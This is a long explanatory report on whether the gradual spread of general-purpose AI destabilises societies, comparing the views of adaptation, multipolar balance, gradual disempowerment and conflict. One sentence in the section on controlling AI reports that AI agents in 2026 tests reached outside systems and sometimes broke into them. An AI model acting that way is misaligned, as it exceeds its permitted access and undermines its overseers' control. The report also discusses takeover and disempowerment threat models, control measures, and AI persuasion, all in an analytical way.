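# Gradual integration of general-purpose AI into society, and whether it destabilises societies

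## What gradual integration is and what would count as destabilising a society

Gradual integration of general-purpose AI is the process by which companies, governments and households adopt AI systems little by little and reorganise around them, until much of ordinary life depends on them. Writers on AI risk usually contrast it with a takeover, in which one system becomes far more capable than everything around it and seizes control in a short time. Whether gradual integration is safer is an open question. Some authors expect societies to adapt as they did to electricity, some expect competition among many systems to keep each one in check, some expect people to lose their say over their own affairs without any visible crisis, and some expect conflict. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly because they use "gradual" and "stable" to mean different things.

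### From a capability to an institution that depends on it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that drafts contracts, writes code and explains a blood test fits this definition, while a chess program or a spam filter does not. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in European Commission guidance, has a similar definition and adds that a general-purpose model can be built into many different downstream products. The law firm CMS points out that the Act also distinguishes a model from the systems built on it. This distinction matters outside the law too, because a model doesn't change anyone's work until it is part of a system that people use.

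In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process further, into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods that widen what AI can do, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption rises. They add that a disruptive technology may need changes in the structure of firms, in social norms and in law before it can spread fully. This report uses "integration" to mean diffusion that has gone far enough for institutions to reorganise around AI and depend on it.

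If a language model can read a patient's notes and write a passable discharge letter, that is a capability, and it makes no difference on a hospital ward yet. There is an adopted product once a software company builds the model into a records system, with logins and checks, and one hospital buys it. Diffusion happens when other hospitals buy it too, and when doctors who tried it once a month start to use it for every patient. Integration comes later, when the hospital has stopped hiring medical secretaries, junior doctors no longer learn to write the letters themselves, the insurer accepts only the software's format, and patients cannot be discharged while the software is down.

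A technology can get stuck at any of these points. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did only one task, so it was not general-purpose AI, but the lesson still applies. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Old records contain that information, but it isn't yet available when a doctor needs a warning to begin treatment.

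Conversely, a small gain in capability can make a product much more useful, so use may rise abruptly even when capability improves gradually. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes two November 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as incremental improvements on their predecessors. Coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, had already been available for months. With the new models, they went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work.

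Diffusion includes deeper use by existing users as well as spread to new ones. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's own business customers from April to November 2026, weekly requests to its large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds grew only 1.4-fold. People who already used AI were giving it harder work, but counts of requests don't show whether their employers had reorganised anything around it.

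### How fast "slow" is

A path is gradual when capability and use grow in steps small enough for societies to respond between them. It is abrupt when capability or its effects grow too fast for that. In November 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to the Swedish news site Omni in *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. That would be abrupt, because hardly any law or retraining programme would take effect in time. Whether a path is gradual also depends on who has to respond. A stock exchange can rewrite its trading rules in months, while a school system may need a decade to change what it teaches, so the same AI progress could be gradual for the exchange and abrupt for the schools.

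Much of the older literature instead measures the speed of "takeoff", the passage of advanced AI from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) collects the main definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These definitions do not specify what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that statisticians could check, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same ratio applies further back, so an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

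Growth that counts as "slow" under Christiano's criterion would still be much faster than 3 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy takes a little over 23 years to double. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. A world that only just met the criterion could double its output in four years and double it again in the fifth, which would take about 47 years at 3 per cent. The first doubling would fit within a single four-year parliamentary term.

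AI Impacts also searched estimates of gross world product for past growth faster than this "slow" takeoff. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. A second, less certain case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC and appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. Both cases are weak evidence because estimates for such remote dates rest on little data. The more informative result is that the Industrial Revolution was slow by Christiano's measure.

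*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI progress could be steady and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output is then 6 per cent above its starting level after one year, 21 per cent after two and 72 per cent after three, and in the fourth year it more than doubles. Over the four years before that, it grows by about 79 per cent, short of the doubling the test requires. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but at first it is too small to have much effect on the total. The test measures growth in the world economy, so it is a poor guide to whether a court or a tax office has had time to react.

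### Four ways for a society to become unstable

Destabilisation can mean unrest or political breakdown, economic dislocation, the collapse of key systems, or a lasting loss of human influence. A society can suffer any one of these without the other three.

The protests against Britain's poll tax, a new flat-rate local charge, are a clear case of unrest unrelated to AI. In March 1990 a demonstration against the tax in London turned into a riot. Margaret Thatcher resigned as prime minister that November, and within a year of the riot the government had announced the end of the tax. Hospitals, banks and power stations kept working throughout. The protest and the wider refusal to pay are fairly good evidence that people still had influence over the state.

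Economic dislocation means that people lose work or income faster than they can replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, although studies of professionals in many other occupations show modest benefits from AI, which assists them more than it replaces them. The job losses did not bring down a government or interrupt essential services, and they are far too small to destabilise a whole country. They are an example of economic dislocation but provide little evidence of how large it could become.

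A key system is one that other activities cannot do without, such as payments, electricity or hospital care. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour or so. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed, and new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far. Most people kept their jobs and never noticed the crash. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) has described a much larger failure, in which lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, weak digital security and fading trust, gradually build up until systems that support one another fail together. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her scenario as a slow convergence that ends in irreversible collapse.

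The fourth sense is the least familiar. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowerment is relative if people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute if they struggle to meet even basic needs. In the relative version, the economy grows quickly without riots or blackouts, and people may live well on dividends or state payments. But the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, drifts towards zero, and machines make more and more of the decisions. Unlike the other three senses, this one is a scenario without a historical precedent, at least not of a whole society that could run without human work. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to appreciate how much institutions depend on human labour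 because nobody has seen them without that dependence.

Two authors can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether a society is stable. A country in 2045 might have 5 per cent growth, quiet streets and good hospitals, while most households live on a state allowance and ministers sign what AI systems have drafted. Somebody who judges stability by output and public order would call it stable, but Kulveit and colleagues would consider it well on the way to catastrophe. If there were then a year of mass strikes, after which parliament reserved certain decisions for human officials, the strikes would be destabilising in the first sense, but in the fourth they might rescue the country. Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including plenty of feedback that makes each harm worse but leaving out feedback that slows it, such as organised opposition.

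### One dominant system, or many of comparable power

A system, or whoever controls it, dominates if it can impose its will on all others. When many systems have comparable power, nobody dominates, because the others can resist, alone or together. The systems need not be equal or good at the same things. The number of systems shows little about whether anyone dominates, since ten thousand copies of one model, all controlled by one company, may act as a single party.

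The market at the end of 2026 looks more like the crowded case. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and no model came first on every test. In Anthropic's own table, Claude Fable 5.2 trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of workplace automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that the leading models tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, unless Fable ran at its most expensive setting. But power also depends on chips, money, access to networks and legal authority, and a tie in one month does not show that rivals will stay level. People could lose power even if AI systems stayed evenly matched, because the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a dominant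 system nor a coordinated grab for power.

### AI at the end of 2026, and the four views

AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, it is an early sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research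 that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. People are still central to the work, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, ranging from 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. Models' judgement lags further behind. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that performance on real research work is falling further behind the well-known forecasts.

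Holders of all four views can accept these findings, because each view depends on something that the findings leave open.

| View | What it predicts | The point on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| Societies adapt | Effects arrive over decades; the harms resemble those of earlier technologies, and institutions learn to manage them | Use goes on lagging behind capability, however fast capability grows |
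| Many systems keep one another in balance | Different systems lead at different tasks, and none can impose its will on the rest | Abilities stay spread out, or rivals stay close enough to resist a leader |
| People lose influence without a visible crisis | Growth continues while human work, votes and spending count for less and less | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |
| Integration provokes organised conflict | Movements form for and against AI, some of them before its largest effects arrive, and divert or break the gradual course | People see the change as a threat while they can still act together |

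## The view that AI spreads slowly and societies adapt

The best-known case for expecting societies to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people can govern AI much as they have governed other powerful technologies, without treating it as a separate species. They don't promise a painless transition, and their precedents include the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. They leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is classified. That omission is a large gap in any account of whether societies will stay stable.

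### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a different factor slows AI at each stage from invention to diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, laws and norms, making four stages in total.

Large language models are an example of an invention. The main obstacle at this stage is herding, in which researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. This limit matters least, since Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

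The second stage turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with a language model inside it. The main obstacle is reliability. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software made more driving possible and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on a public road can kill people. Test results are a poor guide to a product's progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades.

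Early in adoption, people have to learn what a product is good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by the same two authors, gives an example. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to select the thinking model automatically. The example supports the view that adoption is slow, but it also shows that part of the obstacle was a menu that one company could redesign.

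Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for instance to assess the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

Adaptation is the slowest and least predictable stage, because it needs many parties to change together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Law can speed up adaptation. The ESIGN Act of 2000, for example, helped online commerce spread by making electronic signatures legally valid in the United States. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics at the AI Futures Project reject the claims about both slow diffusion and speed limits, and newer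 adoption figures are relevant to that dispute.

### Forty years from the power station to the productive factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, for which they rely on the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Factories then typically had one large steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, the belts and the building, which saved them little. At the turn of the century, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

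The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Finding good layouts took experiments across many industries, and because workers now had more autonomy, firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the early 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened. By then, motors provided a little over half of factory power.

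This is good evidence that a useful technology can exist for a generation without much effect on output, but much weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Factory owners had to scrap buildings and machinery that still worked, whereas a firm that adopts a language model usually has the computers already. The guide concedes that companies can now deploy new capabilities almost instantly, although it counts deployment as only one step in diffusion. AI can also help with the reorganisation by drafting a new workflow and writing the software for it, which electric motors could not do. As with electrification, reorganisation is the slow part, but the forty-year timescale may not apply to AI.

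### Why faster progress would leave the argument standing

When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to *AI as Normal Technology*. Its authors found this strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their thesis.

Even if an AI system could design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, someone would still have to manufacture it and test it on patients, and then regulators would have to approve it. If the trial measures survival after five years, a better model cannot shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on AI's power are, like these, outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they give little space to recursive self-improvement, though they admit that their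 thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to give AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. They recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They also expect companies that keep their AI under control to do better in the market. Among self-driving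 car companies, cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

However, a limit outside the system lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. A hospital that forbids AI to prescribe drugs in 2027 may allow it in 2032 because a competing hospital that already does has lower costs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of social media companies, which competed to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations. Regulators were slow to act, partly because a social harm is much harder to trace to a particular product than a car crash. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be more like the social media case, which markets and regulators handled badly.

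The guide also claims that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn’t even seem particularly hard". In 2026, though, AI laboratories disclosed several cases in which their agents reached outside systems during tests and sometimes broke into them. Known safeguards might have prevented this, but even these laboratories, which have the most expertise, had not applied them well enough.

### Resilience instead of prevention

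Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments prepare for harm from AI than restrict who can have it. They call the first approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning, and the second nonproliferation. Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing model weights.

One reason they give is that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. Another is that restriction concentrates the market. If most software depends on one or two permitted models, a flaw in either could affect much of that software, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They also argue that a society that relied on restriction would be badly prepared if someone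 stole the weights of a dangerous model.

Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password, shows why they would put defences outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. In biology, the corresponding measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

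In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe how societies can adapt in practice. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, treating the capability and the extent of its spread as fixed. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. With phishing, for example, criminal penalties can deter the fraudster, a filter can block the email, and a bank can refund the victim. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society identifies a risk, works out a response and carries it out. A society becomes more resilient as it gets better at this process.

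The argument for resilience has to be separate from the argument about slow diffusion, because attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new model against it the week the model is released. They point out that defenders have caught up before. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites, but better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws gradually strengthened defences.

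Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that governments haven't done the work that resilience requires. Legislatures must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies must improve their defences, whereas restriction can start with an order to a few AI companies. The two strategies also sometimes conflict. Publishing powerful models would help defenders and prevent monopoly if AI is normal technology, but it could be disastrous if a future model proved uncontrollable. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously, while preparing to change course.

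### AI as a relative of markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi share this historical outlook, but their account of adaptation is less comforting. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with the institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate in industrial societies. A market price reduces everything that went into making a product to a single number, and a census reduces a household to a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplified representations coarse-grainings and regard a language model as another one, made from an enormous body of text. All coarse-grainings lose information, and the loss harms some people more than others.

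Farrell and Shalizi take an example from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, grain merchants began to sort grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. This helped honest traders, but the owners of grain elevators, which were large storehouses, could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but had trouble explaining exactly how the owners had used a technical-looking system to cheat them.

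AI in government could have similar effects. Designers train statistical models to perform well on average, even though this makes them perform worse in rare cases. A human official can use an unusual case to refine her understanding of a rule, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Language models that summarise public comments have the same weakness. They are good at finding common themes but poor at picking out the one letter that reports a problem nobody had thought of.

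Farrell and Shalizi don't think the losses always outweigh the gains. Branches of the American armed forces, for example, use different words for the same things, which can cause serious failures when they work together. Language models are very good at translating between such jargons, and could also connect records scattered across dozens of offices. AI also doesn't clearly favour the people at the top. If Chinese leaders used AI-written reports to judge local officials, the officials would learn to write documents that made the reports flattering.

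Farrell and Shalizi's account exposes a problem for the resilience strategy. To adapt, an institution has to notice harms that nobody predicted, and it may become worse at this if it reads complaints through AI summaries. Maoist China is an extreme case of rulers misled by a summary. The central authorities took crops based on provincial statistics that exaggerated the harvests, and more than 30 million people starved. Like the farmers, citizens harmed by AI might know that something was wrong without being able to say what it was. Farrell and Shalizi argue mostly from historical analogy and call their own expectations hesitant, so their account describes how adaptation could fail people without establishing how often it will.

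### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. They argue that chance accounts for so much of the outcome in forecasting and persuasion that people already perform about as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

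The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites earlier results from the ForecastBench test, in which superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public scored about 0.121. Leading AI models scored close to the public at the time. Even the superforecasters' score corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the public.

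AI then improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

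These results do not quite contradict the prediction. The Cup covers much more than geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists questions on limits to data-centre construction, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. The Cup also ranks entrants individually, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means only that the difference was too small to detect statistically. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head contests.

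Evidence from sport gives some support to the idea of a ceiling. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and all four picked the same result as most likely in 92 per cent of matches. But football differs from geopolitics, and these were general models, while the strongest entrants in forecasting tournaments are specialised systems.

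If chance sets the limit on forecasting, people and machines should end up equally accurate. They would also be equally accurate for a while if machines were about to overtake people, so the 2026 results can't yet separate the two explanations. The prediction would be refuted if AI scored better than trained teams on political questions over several seasons. Forecasts of policy effects need a separate test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier it did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

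Another dispute is over whether human ability includes the tools people use. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools, including AI, as well as biology. This is a reasonable description of people, but it could make the prediction empty, because a team that copied the best AI's forecasts would never lose to it. The comparison is informative only if the team's tools stay as simple as the original wording requires.

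### Can AI persuade people against their own interests?

The second prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

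In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

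The researchers then spent eight hours coaching 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster.

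This doesn't contradict the prediction as worded either, because changing an opinion about policy isn't an action and requires no sacrifice. The last experiment comes closer to contradicting it, because AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. That is a fair point about self-interest, but it means the prediction covers very little of what matters in politics, where a campaign can win by changing opinions and raising donations without anyone acting against their own interests.

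The results weaken the reasoning behind both predictions more than the predictions themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of human thought is irrelevant in most areas. In the persuasion experiments, however, speed and volume accounted for AI's entire measured advantage over coached debaters. In forecasting, *Tetlock Among the Machines* says AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. In both fields, AI may outperform a skilled person without having better judgement, because it gets through so much more material.

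### What would count against the thesis

Some critics complain that nothing could refute *AI as Normal Technology*, since fast or slow diffusion and large or small harms would all count as normal. The guide gives grounds for this complaint by describing its central claim as almost tautological to many readers. The claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that people can intervene at many points in between. The complaint is largely right about this framework, which can't show on its own that people will intervene successfully.

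Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology includes claims that could prove false. They expect transformative effects to take decades, adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and badly controlled AI to fail commercially. If by 2031 courts, hospitals and electricity grids in several large countries had handed most of their important decisions to AI, with little reorganisation beforehand, the prediction of slow diffusion would have been wrong, even if people still called AI normal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric, and they plan to turn their own test of AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform whole fields. But they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and they haven't said how much adoption, in which fields and by what date, would contradict their view.

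## The view that many different AI systems share the work and none dominates

Some writers are hopeful for a different reason. They expect AI to remain a crowd of systems with different strengths, none of which can rule the rest. The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, such as memory, planning and skill with language.
2. Improving a system on one dimension costs something on others.
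3. So no system is best at everything.
4. So no system dominates.
5. So integration stays balanced.

Few authors accept all five steps. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues for the first three in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), and comes close to the fourth by dismissing the idea of a takeover by superhuman AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel defend the first step and doubt that AI will outdo people at virtually everything, but they don't conclude that domination is impossible. Other authors expect many systems because of how engineers build software and what customers will pay for, so they don't need the first two steps. None of these authors argues for the fifth step, which matters most to a society.

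### Kelly's five claims

Kelly was answering people who feared that superhuman AI would take every job and drive humans extinct. He thought the fear rested on five assumptions without evidence, and he offered five claims in their place:

- Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
- Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs.
- Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials.
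- The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
- Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly supports the first claim mainly with examples from animals. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though its mind is weaker than ours in other ways. Kelly compares the supposed ladder of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so in his view a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Machines fit the same pattern, since a calculator beats anyone at arithmetic and can do little else. He expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't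 exist in nature, much as they invented aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings.

His second claim is that human intelligence is specialised, having evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. A mind that did everything would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs but excellent at none, because engineers must always trade one quality against another. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, there are machines that run faster, lift more or cut better than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

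The argument depends heavily on this trade-off, because one system could otherwise lead on every dimension, however many there are. Suppose one system scores 9 for planning and 8 for memory, and another scores 6 and 5. The first is better whatever weight each ability gets. The second would lead on memory only if the first had to give up memory to get better at planning. A pocket knife involves such trade-offs because it has to fit in a pocket, whereas an AI company can buy more chips. Researchers would have to measure whether AI systems face similar trade-offs, and Kelly's critics have published rebuttals on this point.

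One system might still dominate even if none is best at everything. Squirrels are better than people at finding acorns, but people decide whether to cut down the forest. To dominate, a system needs to lead only in the abilities that bring control, such as strategy, persuasion or breaking into computers.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against ranking minds. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the "linear model", which assumes that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. In this model, AI starts out narrow, reaches human level and then passes it. Predictions of an exponential explosion in intelligence also need a single scale to measure the growth.

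One problem with the model is that the meaning of "human level" keeps changing. Mastery of chess counted as a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it. Another problem is that any overall score depends on how the tester weights different tasks, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible one gives a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that such formulas measure any single thing. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it works for a broader range of both. Since there are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them, generality comes in degrees, along a vast number of dimensions.

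Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields, worse than people in others, and prone to errors few people would make, even in its best fields. A program that identifies thousands of objects might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such an error would prove that the program understands nothing only if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, though critics often treat it as proof. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which image classifiers that seemed to be fooled by doctored pictures were responding consistently to features people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions without being thought to lack general intelligence.

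They therefore warn that odd failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. This makes AI's blunders much less reassuring, because a system that miscounts the people in a photograph might still plan a military campaign better than any general staff. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to have a mix of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses than to become a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. As long as human and machine minds have different architectures, people will probably keep some advantages, but those advantages may not be in areas that give people power. AI's strangeness could also make danger harder to see. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent could be caught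 off guard.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) take the possibility of broadly superhuman AI more seriously. In *From AGI to ASI*, they accept that progress may be uneven, but they examine routes to a system that would outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually any task, even if the experts had ten years. They also point out that a developer can train one copy of a system as a specialist and then run many copies of that specialist. One company could therefore own the best system for law, the best for chemistry and the best for cyberattack, and might dominate even if no single system were best at everything.

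### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler also expects many systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which superhuman ability comes from many systems that each perform a bounded task. His reasons for expecting this are unrelated to limits on intelligence.

He starts from the tasks AI researchers do, such as searching for better network designs and testing them. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up these too. Developers then use the improved tools to build services for customers. One of these services is developing new services, which makes the arrangement general. When a customer needs something no existing system can do, development services interpret the request, suggest designs, then build and test a new system. Recursive self-improvement happens across the network of tools,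 so no single agent has to rewrite its own code.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. But its task is still to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done. Training the system to translate well and efficiently concentrates its computation on translation. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to plan for the future or seek power.

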